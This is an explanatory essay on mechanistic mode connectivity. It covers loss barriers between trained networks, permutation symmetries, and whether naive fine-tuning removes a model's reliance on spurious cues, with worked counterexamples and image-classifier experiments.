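# Mechanistic mode connectivity and why naive fine-tuning may leave a model's mechanisms intact

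## Paths between trained networks, and what it means to share a mechanism

Mechanistic mode connectivity concerns neural networks that perform the same task equally well while relying on different features of the input, and how well the networks lying between them perform. Suppose that two image classifiers label photographs of animals with equal accuracy, but one relies on the animal's shape and the other on the background, because in its training pictures the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Could an engineer turn the second classifier into the first by a long series of small adjustments, without passing through a bad classifier?

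Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues took up this question in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), partly for a practical reason. A developer who finds that a model relies on backgrounds will often fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data, in this case pictures whose backgrounds don't help predict the label. Whether that works depends on which networks ordinary training can reach from the current one. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different features if there is a barrier of poor performance on the straight line between them. Testing this conjecture requires definitions of "straight line", "barrier" and, above all, "rely on".

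### Loss, weight space and barriers

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. One complete setting of the weights is a point, θ, in weight space, which has one dimension per weight, often millions. Training moves this point to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a dataset. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly computes the loss on a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A minimizer is a setting of the weights, reached by training, at which the loss on a dataset is close to zero. Fine-tuning starts from a minimizer for one dataset and continues training on another. It is naive when no part of the training procedure is designed to change which features the model relies on.

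A large network has very many minimizers, and low loss alone does not show whether a classifier uses shape or background. The background here is a spurious attribute, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Networks often rely on such features because of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest attribute that predicts the label. To demonstrate this bias, Lubana and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 50,000 artificial inputs containing two attributes, each a perfect predictor of the label. The first attribute needed only one cut-off to separate the two labels, while the second needed several because the labels alternated along its range. The trained network relied on the easier attribute and ignored the harder one. Scrambling the harder attribute in the test data left the loss unchanged,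 while scrambling the easier one raised the loss by almost nineteen times its original value.

Given two minimizers θ₁ and θ₂, the simplest route between them is the linear path

γ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Every weight slides at a constant rate from its value in the first network to its value in the second, and the endpoints determine the path completely. A quadratic path has one adjustable part, a third set of weights θ₁₂:

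γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

The path bends towards θ₁₂ but usually doesn't touch it; at the halfway point, the network is one half θ₁₂ and one quarter each endpoint. Finding a good θ₁₂ requires a training run. The procedure, from *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018), picks a random t, computes the loss at that point on the curve, adjusts θ₁₂ to lower it while holding the endpoints fixed, and repeats until the loss is low along the whole curve. A quadratic path therefore depends on the data used to find it, so a curve with low loss on photographs with informative backgrounds may have high loss on photographs without them.

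The loss barrier on a linear path is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over t of [ L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − ((1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)) ].

Under the paper's first definition, two minimizers are mode connected along a path if the loss on the path never rises above the weighted average of their own losses. They are linearly connected if this holds on the straight line between them. Suppose two ten-class classifiers have losses of 0.01 and 0.03, and the network halfway between them does no better than random guessing. Its cross-entropy loss is about 2.3, while the weighted average at that point is 0.02, so the barrier is at least 2.28 and the two classifiers are not linearly connected.

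### What was known about paths before 2022

Separately trained networks can be joined by paths of low loss, though the usual picture before 2018 was of separate valleys with a minimizer at the bottom of each. Garipov and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, twice from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Midway along the straight line between the two trained networks, the test error reached 90%, the error rate of guessing, which seemed to support the picture of separate valleys. But across a range of architectures, they could join such pairs by curves with a single bend, along which loss and error stayed nearly constant. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They used a technique from molecular physics, stringing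 a chain of intermediate networks between two minimizers and letting it settle into regions of lower loss. They concluded that minimizers are better seen as points on one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

The function a network computes can change a good deal along these curves while the loss hardly moves. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along the curve. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as a combination of the two endpoints. Combining them could not have improved on a single network if both had made identical errors.

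Straight paths of low loss also exist, under narrower conditions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. When they copied the network at its random starting weights, error along the straight line between the two trained networks rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. When the copies first shared a short stretch of training, error rose by less than 2%, which they counted as no barrier. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, needed 20%. Giving the copies the full training time after the split made no difference in the two architectures tested, which suggests that the barrier did not disappear merely because a later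 split left the copies less time to drift apart.

Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained network is an extreme case of shared early training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and several other kinds of image. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same task, but clear barriers between two networks trained on that task from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. On one set of ordinary photographs, the fine-tuned pair were 193 units apart in weight space, while the pair trained from scratch were 815 units apart. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. Lubana and colleagues later applied the same test to a model before and after fine-tuning, rather than to two fine-tuned copies.

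Some barriers arise only because two networks order their neurons differently. Suppose the first hidden neuron of one network responds to wheels and the second to wings, while another network has the two in the opposite order. The networks can compute exactly the same function, because reordering a layer's neurons, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, a property called permutation symmetry. But if we average the two networks' weights, both neurons respond partly to wheels and partly to wings, and the resulting network may be useless. In 2021, Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured that, for sufficiently wide networks trained with SGD, some reordering of one network's neurons will very probably make the barrier to the other small.

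They proved a much narrower result, which concerns two-layer networks at initialization, before any training, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). The experimental support is better but depends on width. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa joined large ResNets by straight lines after reordering but could not do the same for thin models. ResNet-20 needed 32 times its usual width. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that networks this wide show almost no barrier even without reordering, once one rescales the confidence of the averaged network's predictions. It is therefore unclear how much of the earlier success was due to reordering.

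Lubana and colleagues account for the hypothesis before they call two networks linearly disconnected. They pair up neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, reorder one network to match the other, and check again for a barrier. They set aside other symmetries, such as doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next, arguing that ordinary training rarely produces two networks that differ in this way.

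"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" also criticizes the earlier work because most of its experiments compared networks trained on the same data with similar procedures. Because of simplicity bias, these networks probably learned to rely on the same attributes. That may partly explain why researchers found paths between them so easily, and it leaves open whether a network that classifies by shape is connected at all to one that classifies by background.

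### Defining a mechanism by what a model ignores

Lubana and colleagues need a precise test for whether two models use the same features, so they start with a model of how the data are generated. Each image comes from a list of latent attributes, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), which can vary independently of one another. A generating process turns the list into an image and a label. In the running example, z₁ is the animal's shape and z₂ is the background. The process is invertible, so each image corresponds to exactly one list. An experimenter can make an attribute spurious by tying its value to the label in the training data.

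A unit intervention sets one attribute to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. Applying it to an image means recovering the image's attributes, changing one, and generating a new image, called a counterfactual. The counterfactual keeps the original label. For example, changing the background in a picture of a cow can put the cow on sand without altering its shape. Applying the intervention to every image in a dataset gives a counterfactual dataset.

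A model is invariant to an intervention on an attribute if the intervention does not raise its loss, averaged over the values the attribute might take. Randomly replacing the backgrounds leaves the shape classifier's loss unchanged but sharply raises the background classifier's loss, and randomly replacing the shapes does the reverse. The definition uses average loss rather than individual predictions, but the difference is small for a minimizer, because a model whose average loss stays near zero must still label nearly every altered image correctly.

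The paper's first proposition is meant to make it unnecessary to test every combination of interventions. According to the proposition, a model invariant to each of two interventions is invariant to both together, and a model that fails one of them fails the combination, so m attributes require only m tests. The proof, however, treats invariance as holding for every possible input, which is stronger than an unchanged average loss on one dataset. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among three attributes, each of which predicts the label in the dataset. Randomizing any one attribute does no harm because the other two outvote it, but randomizing two does. If the attributes were tested only one at a time on that dataset, the classifier would seem to rely on none of them.

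Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the model with weights θ is invariant. The central definition is that two models are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). The shape classifier is invariant only to the background intervention, and the background classifier only to the shape intervention, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar. A third classifier that needs both attributes is invariant to neither intervention, so its set is empty and it is dissimilar to both of the others.

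Under the last definition, two minimizers are mechanistically connected along a path if they are mode connected along it on every counterfactual dataset as well as on the original one. The paper's informal explanation is that all networks on such a path are mechanistically similar to each other. The formal wording also requires both endpoints to have low loss on each counterfactual dataset. Read literally, that would exclude even two identical shape classifiers if shape is one of the interventions, since neither can label animals with scrambled shapes. The paper's experiments use a looser sense, in which performance on the counterfactual data does not get worse along the path. In either sense, ordinary mode connectivity does not guarantee mechanistic connectivity. A path from the background classifier to the shape classifier might keep the loss low on the original photographs throughout,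 but still cross from networks that fail on randomized backgrounds to networks that do not.

Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" to refer to which changes to the input affect a model's performance. In interpretability research, the word generally refers to something inside the network, such as a circuit of neurons that carries out a step of the computation. With their definition, anyone who can produce the altered test sets can compare two models without examining their internals. But two networks with quite different internal workings also count as sharing a mechanism whenever their invariances coincide. For example, one shape classifier might trace outlines and another might count legs and horns. If both ignore backgrounds and fail when shapes change, they share a mechanism under this definition.

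A finer list of attributes, with separate entries for outline and body parts, could distinguish them. Similarity is relative to the interventions the experimenter chooses, so if lighting is not on the list, a difference in how two models handle it will go unnoticed. The comparison is also all or nothing, so it puts a model that relies slightly on the background in the same category as one that relies on nothing else.

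Networks that share a mechanism can still give different answers. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined groups of networks joined by straight lines of low loss. When the networks did not fit their training data perfectly, substantially fewer examples were classified correctly by every member of a group than their individual accuracies would suggest. Lubana and colleagues count interventions rather than examples because they are concerned with how a model behaves when the data change.

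The strongest assumption is about the generating process. Nobody has a complete list of the independent attributes of real photographs, or a reliable way to change one while keeping the rest fixed. Lubana and colleagues therefore add artificial attributes, which they call cues, to existing image datasets so that they can remove or randomize them.

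## What the theory proves, and in which direction

### Some low-loss path exists

Proposition 2 of Lubana and colleagues answers the opening question about the two animal classifiers. Two minimizers on the same dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if they are invariant to different interventions. If the network has enough surplus neurons, some continuous path joins two such minimizers without a rise in loss. The proposition does not limit how much the path may curve.

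Lubana and colleagues derive it from a theorem in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021). If a network with the fewest neurons needed for zero loss can reach it in only one way, apart from reordering its neurons, then each ordering is an isolated point in weight space. Adding one neuron to each layer connects all of these points. The spare neuron starts with an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change to match a working neuron's without affecting the output. The working neuron's outgoing weight then shifts to the copy, with the sum of the two held constant. This leaves the original neuron spare, and repeating the process can produce any order.

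The network computes the same function all along this route, so the route cannot connect a network that relies on background to one that relies on shape. Proposition 2 requires the stronger claim that the connected set contains every zero-loss setting of the weights. Şimşek and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and infinitely many data points covering the whole input space. But any network with zero loss on such data gives the right output for every possible input, so no two such networks could rely on different attributes. Dissimilar minimizers exist only because real data leave gaps, such as the missing photographs of cows on sand, so this theorem does not establish Proposition 2.

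Lubana and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Nguyen, which gives better support. It applies to networks whose layers do not widen with depth and whose activations are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025), Nguyen proved that the weights with loss below any given level form one connected set if the first hidden layer has more than twice as many neurons as there are training examples. The result covers finite datasets and any mechanism, but for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that layer would need more than 100,000 neurons. Nguyen later reduced the requirement to one more neuron than there are examples, which is still far more than one extra neuron per layer.

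Some condition on width is necessary. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) constructs a narrow two-layer ReLU network in which the optimizers AdamW and Muon reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects.

### The conjecture and its converse

Conjecture 1 is that if two minimizers on a dataset cannot be linearly connected, up to architectural symmetries, their models must be mechanistically dissimilar. "Up to architectural symmetries" means that a barrier counts only if it remains after every change of weights, such as reordering neurons, that the architecture guarantees will not change the function.

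| Claim | If | Then | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture 1 | a barrier survives all symmetries | the mechanisms differ | experiments |
| Its contrapositive (equivalent) | the mechanisms are the same | some symmetry removes the barrier | the same experiments |
| Its converse (a separate claim) | the line has no barrier | the mechanisms are the same | false in general |
| Theorem 1 | the mechanisms differ in complexity | a barrier survives reordering | an argument for an idealized network |

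*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states the conjecture in the correct direction. Lubana and colleagues are less consistent. They caption their fine-tuning plots "Linearly connected minimizers exhibit mechanistic similarity", which is the converse, but write in their conclusion that their claims do not rule out a linear connection between dissimilar models.

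The difference matters because their argument about fine-tuning needs the converse:

1. Naive fine-tuning usually leaves a model linearly connected to the pretrained one.
2. Linearly connected models share their mechanisms.
3. Naive fine-tuning therefore usually leaves the mechanisms as they were.

Conjecture 1 cannot supply the second step, because it applies only to pairs with a barrier. It instead supports the practical idea that pushing a model across a barrier will change its mechanism.

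The first step is empirical, and Lubana and colleagues take it from Neyshabur and colleagues, who tested for barriers only between fine-tuned copies. The copies also stayed close to the pretrained weights. On ordinary photographs, they were 165 units away, closer than two copies were to each other. This makes a connection to the pretrained model plausible, but there can be a barrier between two models even when they are close together.

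### The argument for a one-layer network

In an appendix, Lubana and colleagues set out to prove the conjecture for a simple case. The network has one hidden layer of N neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/N) Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ and reaches zero loss. The inputs are like those in the simplicity-bias demonstration. Each attribute has a complexity K, which in that demonstration was 0 for the easier attribute and 4 for the harder one. An attribute with K = 4 takes values around −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which have labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively.

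The argument uses three lemmas. By Lemma 2, if two minimizers are linearly connected, they have the same activation pattern (the record of which neurons are active) on every training input. The prediction on each training input must stay constant along the line between the minimizers, because both ends have zero loss and no barrier lies between them. A neuron that switched on or off would bend the prediction upward, and no other neuron could cancel the bend because every neuron enters the sum with a positive sign. So no neuron can switch, except in borderline cases where its input is exactly zero at one end.

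Lemma 3 restates an earlier result on simplicity bias, that gradient descent finds a model invariant to every attribute except the simplest predictive one. Lemma 4 shows that models using attributes of different complexity cannot have matching activation patterns under any reordering of their neurons, because the neurons are active on different shares of the inputs. Theorem 1 combines the three results to show that if two minimizers rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering makes them linearly connected.

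Theorem 1 proves a restricted form of the converse of Conjecture 1, although Lubana and colleagues present it as verifying the conjecture in the simple setting. The conjecture starts from a barrier, whereas the theorem starts from different mechanisms and derives a barrier. The theorem is equivalent to the claim that linearly connected models rely on attributes of equal complexity, which is the result the fine-tuning argument requires.

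The proof also has gaps. In Lemma 4, the probability that a neuron is active is 1/(2K), which is undefined for K = 0, although according to the appendix all neurons stay active in that case. A more basic problem is that the network as written is a sum of ReLUs with positive signs, which is a convex function. A convex function that equals 0 at two points cannot rise to 1 between them, so the network cannot compute the alternating labels of a K = 4 attribute from that attribute alone. Theorem 1 is best read as a plausible account of why complexity matters.

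In the conjecture's own direction, the appendix proves that if some reordering makes two minimizers' patterns match on all the data, the line between them has no barrier. Proving the conjecture from this result would also require showing that models with the same invariances have matching patterns, which nobody has done. The remaining support is experimental. In the appendix's test, two networks trained separately on the K = 4 attribute became linearly connected after reordering, while a K = 0 network and a K = 4 network did not. The image experiments extend the evidence to larger networks.

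### Testing both directions on two neurons

With N = 2, the network is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ½[ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x)].

Suppose the training data are (1, 1) with label 1 and (0, 0) with label 0, so that either coordinate predicts the label. Both neurons have weights (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. At a point t on the line between the models, both neurons have weights (1 − t, t). The prediction for (1, 1) is ½[1 + 1] = 1 and the prediction for (0, 0) is 0, so the loss is zero along the whole line. But on the input (1, 0), model A predicts 1 and model B predicts 0. The models are therefore linearly connected but mechanistically dissimilar, which refutes the unrestricted converse. The example does not contradict Conjecture 1, because there is no barrier, or Theorem 1, because the two attributes are equally simple.

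Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception but regard it as "practically not feasible". They argue that gradient training favours solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin, and that these solutions use all equally simple attributes. A network trained on data containing both attributes would therefore learn both.

The example supports that much. Each training step on (1, 1) changes both coordinates of an active neuron by the same amount. If both neurons start active with small weights, they end near (½, ½), giving model C. But C fails when either coordinate changes, while A ignores the second, so A and C are also dissimilar. The line between them also has zero loss. Training from small weights on data where only the first coordinate varies produces a model very close to A, so A is not an artificial construction.

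Fine-tuning can even follow such a line. If model A is trained further on all four combinations of 0 and 1, labelled by the second coordinate, gradient descent on the squared error moves both neurons from (1, 0) to (0, 1) almost exactly along the straight line. The loss on the two original examples stays near zero throughout, so naive fine-tuning replaces the mechanism without meeting a barrier. Lubana and colleagues accept in their conclusion that naive fine-tuning can work if the desired mechanism is about as complex as the spurious one. Their pessimism applies to spurious attributes that are much simpler than the desired ones.

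A second example shows why the conjecture must allow for symmetries. The inputs are the numbers 1 and −1, both with label 1. A network with weights 2 and −2 predicts 1 for each, because a different neuron responds to each input. A network with weights −2 and 2 computes the same function. Halfway between them, both weights are 0 and the network predicts 0, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the two identical and removes the barrier.

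Swapping neurons does not always remove the barrier. In one counterexample, four inputs each have a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 in the other three, and all have label 1. One network has neurons with weights (2, 2, −2, −2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), and another has (2, −2, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, −2, 2). Both predict 1 on every input. Whichever way their neurons are paired, the network halfway between them predicts 0 on two of the four inputs. If the possible interventions only exchange these inputs for one another, both models are invariant to every intervention. The models then share a mechanism but still have a barrier between them, so Conjecture 1 fails for this very narrow network.

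The conjecture in general probably depends on network width. Its contrapositive resembles the 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues about reordering neurons, but applies only to models that share a mechanism. Reordering failed to connect the thin ResNets, which suggests that the contrapositive also requires wide networks.

### Which symmetries to allow for

The main text of "Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" uses the phrase "up to architectural symmetries", while the appendix uses "up to permutations of neurons". Lubana and colleagues treat the two as nearly equivalent because they consider only minimizers that ordinary training is likely to reach.

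Barriers would mean very little without such a restriction on which minimizers count, because rescaling alone can make the barrier between two minimizers arbitrarily large, as Zhao and colleagues proved. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct product is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but their midpoint multiplies the input by about 25.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest, much as Lubana and colleagues do, that gradient descent may avoid such unbalanced solutions.

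That defence is weaker for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because ordinary training produces transformers that differ by more than a reordering. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small transformers from different random starting weights, then searched for changes that would lower the barrier without changing the function each model computes. Besides reordering neurons, they could rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer, as long as they rotated the surrounding weights to match.

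| Models and data | Barrier, no alignment | Reordering only | Rotations allowed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

A researcher who tried only reordering would have classed the vision transformers as linearly disconnected and therefore, under the appendix's version of the conjecture, as relying on different mechanisms. The remaining 0.41 for the language models is no stronger evidence of a difference. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, object that the method of Theus and colleagues does not account for other symmetries in the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different positions in its input.

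The extent of those symmetries depends on how the model represents position. In the original transformer, each attention head multiplies its query and key matrices together directly, so any invertible matrix can be inserted between them, along with its inverse, without changing the result. Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which places a position-dependent rotation between the two matrices. Tran and colleagues proved that only changes compatible with every such rotation still cancel. For a head of 64 dimensions, this reduces the symmetry's free parameters from 4,096 to 64. Whether a barrier is an artefact of symmetry or a real difference could therefore depend on the type of transformer.

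Other near-symmetries come from the data. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that real inputs often occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Changes to the weights can then leave a network's behaviour almost unchanged on the inputs it receives while altering it substantially on other inputs. Models A and B differ in this way because their training data lie on a single line through the input space. A search that allowed these changes would remove barriers between models with different mechanisms, so the conjecture has to exclude such changes.

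Even for reordering alone, finding the best match between two networks is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Lubana and colleagues use a greedy method that matches one layer at a time, so a barrier that remains after their search may reflect a reordering that the method missed.

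## Experiments on image and text classifiers

### Images with a planted cue

To test their conjecture on larger networks, Lubana and colleagues needed classifiers whose mechanisms they already knew. They added an easy cue to ordinary training images and relied on simplicity bias to make the networks use it. In their version of CIFAR-10, the cue is a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position gives the label. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, attaches a Fashion-MNIST picture of clothing to each CIFAR-10 image, with one type of clothing for each class.

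The experiments also varied the share of training images that carried a cue. If 60% of the images have one, the other 40% are ordinary photographs, so a network can reach a low loss only by also learning something about the objects.

Four test sets reveal which attribute a model relies on:

| Test | Test images | A model that uses only the object | A model that follows any cue |
|---|---|---|---|
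| No cue (NC) | cue removed | high accuracy | depends on what else it learned |
| Cue (C) | cue matches the label | same as NC | near 100% |
| Randomized cue (RC) | cue chosen at random | same as NC | near guessing |
| Randomized image (RI) | cue kept, photograph replaced | near guessing | near 100% |

In the RI test, the correct answer is the class that the cue indicates. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Dominoes and 1% on CIFAR-100.

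### Curved paths but no straight ones

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13, two standard image networks, on images with cues and on images without them. They could easily connect a model that relied on the cue to one that ignored it by a quadratic path without a barrier. This supports Proposition 2 and shows that a simple curve can connect mechanistically dissimilar models. However, models at different points along the curve responded differently when the cue or the photograph changed, so the curve did not preserve a mechanism.

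They found no linear connection between the same models, even after reordering one model's neurons to match the other's. This fits Conjecture 1 but only weakly supports it, because separately trained networks often have a barrier between them even when they learned from the same data, and reordering does not always remove it at ordinary widths. Showing that the cue causes the barrier would require a comparison with two ResNet-18 models that share a mechanism, and Lubana and colleagues describe such a comparison only for their one-layer network.

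### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is cleaner, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and the neurons largely keep their positions in the network. Lubana and colleagues took models trained with cues and trained them for another 100 passes through photographs without cues. They repeated this with several initial learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step.

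At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model stayed linearly connected to the original on images with cues, and the two models responded similarly to the counterfactual tests. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the resulting model ignored the cue. The barrier appeared where the mechanism had changed, as Conjecture 1 requires. The runs without barriers also fit its converse, at least for a cue this simple. But a higher learning rate changes several things at once, including how far the weights move, so these runs cannot establish that crossing a barrier made the model ignore the cue.

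Later work also suggests that the learning rate matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examined a small two-layer regression network. At small rates, the network fitted the new task while staying close to its pretrained features, whereas large rates encouraged it to learn new ones. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large rates to less reliance on spurious attributes.

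Lubana and colleagues do not recommend large learning rates as a remedy. A large rate tends to distort what the model learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning then needs about as much data as training from scratch. When they fine-tuned at a large rate with only 2,500 photographs, the models became insensitive to the cue but often classified plain photographs poorly.

When every training image had a cue that matched its label, fine-tuning produced a barrier and a new mechanism even at a small learning rate. Such a model has learned nothing about the objects, so it has no other mechanism to reuse once the cues disappear. A model trained with cues on only some images can already classify many images without them, and fine-tuning can improve on that without altering its response to the cue, so the shortcut is more likely to survive.

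### Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images

Lubana and colleagues then compared ways of removing the cue when clean data are scarce. They trained ResNet-18 models on 47,500 images, of which 60% to 90% had cues, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 different images without cues. The accuracies for CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data, in percent, are:

| Method | NC | C | RC | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning, small rate (0.001) | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
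| Naive fine-tuning, medium rate (0.01) | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch on the clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

The small-rate model relies on the object mainly when there is no box. Its accuracy on plain photographs is 75.8%, so a developer who tested it only on these would not notice that it still uses the box. Adding a correctly placed box raises accuracy to 98.7%. Moving the box to a random position lowers accuracy to 17.5%, even though the object is still visible. A model that always followed the box would score about 10% on this test, because a random position is correct one time in ten. When a different photograph replaces the original, the model still gives the class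 indicated by the box in 90.1% of cases.

Fine-tuning may leave the model's reliance on boxes intact simply because none of the 2,500 clean photographs contains a box. Relying on boxes therefore never raises the loss during fine-tuning, so gradient descent has no such error to correct. This explanation does not involve loss barriers.

Last-layer retraining freezes the rest of the network and trains a new final layer on the clean images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gave reason to expect this to work. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against different backgrounds, a trained network computed its scores for bird and background almost independently and added them in the last layer. A new last layer could in principle keep the bird score and drop the background score. But to learn which score to drop, it needs examples in which the spurious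 attribute is present and misleading, and the clean images include none. On the CIFAR-10 images, retraining reduced the RI score to 57.1%, still far above chance.

Linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which trains a new last layer first and then the whole network, left the model more reliant on the cue than last-layer retraining did. A network trained from scratch never encountered the cue and so did not rely on it, but its accuracy on plain photographs was only 47.5%. Pretraining on the flawed data therefore raised the accuracy of the model fine-tuned at a small learning rate by more than 28 points.

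At the medium rate, the cue had less influence when more of the pretraining data contained it. The RI score fell from 83.4% with 60% cue data to 46.6% with 90%, while RC rose from 23.6% to 49.6%. With more cue data, the original model had fewer plain photographs to learn from and presumably less to reuse. This would be a milder version of the result for perfect correlation. However, the trend did not appear on Dominoes, and at the small rate on CIFAR-10 the RI score stayed near 90% for every proportion of cue data.

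### Pushing a model across a barrier

CBFT turns Conjecture 1 into a training method. To move the weights θ until a barrier separates them from the original weights θ_C, the method minimizes

L_CBFT = L_CE(clean images; θ) + L_B + (1/K) L_I,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and K is the number of classes. The first term keeps the model accurate on the clean images.

The barrier term is

L_B = E_t | 1 − L_CE(cue data; (1 − t)θ + tθ_C) |.

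At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the two models, usually near the middle. It measures the loss there on the original cue data and adjusts θ to bring that loss closer to 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without this target the method could keep raising the loss indefinitely.

A barrier guarantees at most that the new mechanism differs from the old one, so the invariance term specifies the difference:

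L_I = Σₖ ‖ r̄ₖ(cue data) − r̄ₖ(clean images) ‖².

Here r̄ₖ is the average activation in the network's second-to-last layer over images of class k. Making the two averages equal leaves the last layer with little trace of the cue.

On CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data, CBFT scores 1.7 points lower on plain photographs than fine-tuning with a small learning rate. But its NC, C and RC scores are within three points of one another and its RI score is at chance, which is almost exactly what a model that uses only the object would produce.

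Lubana and colleagues also ran the method without each of its two special terms. With 60% cue data, they obtained:

| Dataset | Version of CBFT | NC | C | RC | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | full | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | no barrier term | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | no invariance term | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | full | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
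| CIFAR-100 | no barrier term | 44.7 | 99.8 | 17.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | no invariance term | 43.2 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 12.5 |

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* concludes that a model cannot break its reliance on the cue without the barrier term. That is true of CIFAR-100 but overstated for CIFAR-10, where the invariance term alone gave an RC score of 69.3%, compared with 17.5% for fine-tuning at a small learning rate.

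The version without the barrier term is also the fairest baseline for the full method. Both of CBFT's special terms use the original cue data, while the competing methods fine-tune only on clean images, so some of CBFT's lead over them may come from the extra data. A developer who no longer had the original data could not use CBFT.

On Dominoes with 80% cue data, the model trained without the invariance term scored 71.3% on photographs alone but only 20.1% when the matching clothing was attached. Lubana and colleagues describe this model as anti-correlated with the cue, and say it produced a barrier by learning to avoid the class that the clothing indicated. But accuracy was also low, at 22.2%, with randomly chosen clothing, which usually indicates a wrong class. Avoiding a wrong class should not lower accuracy. The attached picture may simply have disrupted the model, since attaching one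 also lowered the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on clean photographs, from 48.5% to 31%.

CBFT works less well when the cue is very common and the task is hard. On CIFAR-100 with 90% cue data, it still scores 46.0% on RI, where a model that ignored the cue would score about 1%. Small-rate fine-tuning scores lower, at 30.9%. CBFT does better than small-rate fine-tuning on plain photographs and randomized cues, but its model is still far from invariant to the cue.

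### Differences that nobody planted

The image models rely on different attributes because the researchers designed their training data that way. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found similar divisions among text classifiers that differed only by chance. The classifiers were copies of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, fine-tuned on the same data for each task. They differed only in the order of that data and, on two of the three tasks, in the random starting weights of the final layer.

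One task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often succeed by checking whether the two sentences share words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge praised the author" and "The author praised the judge", and the diagnostic test set HANS contains many of them.

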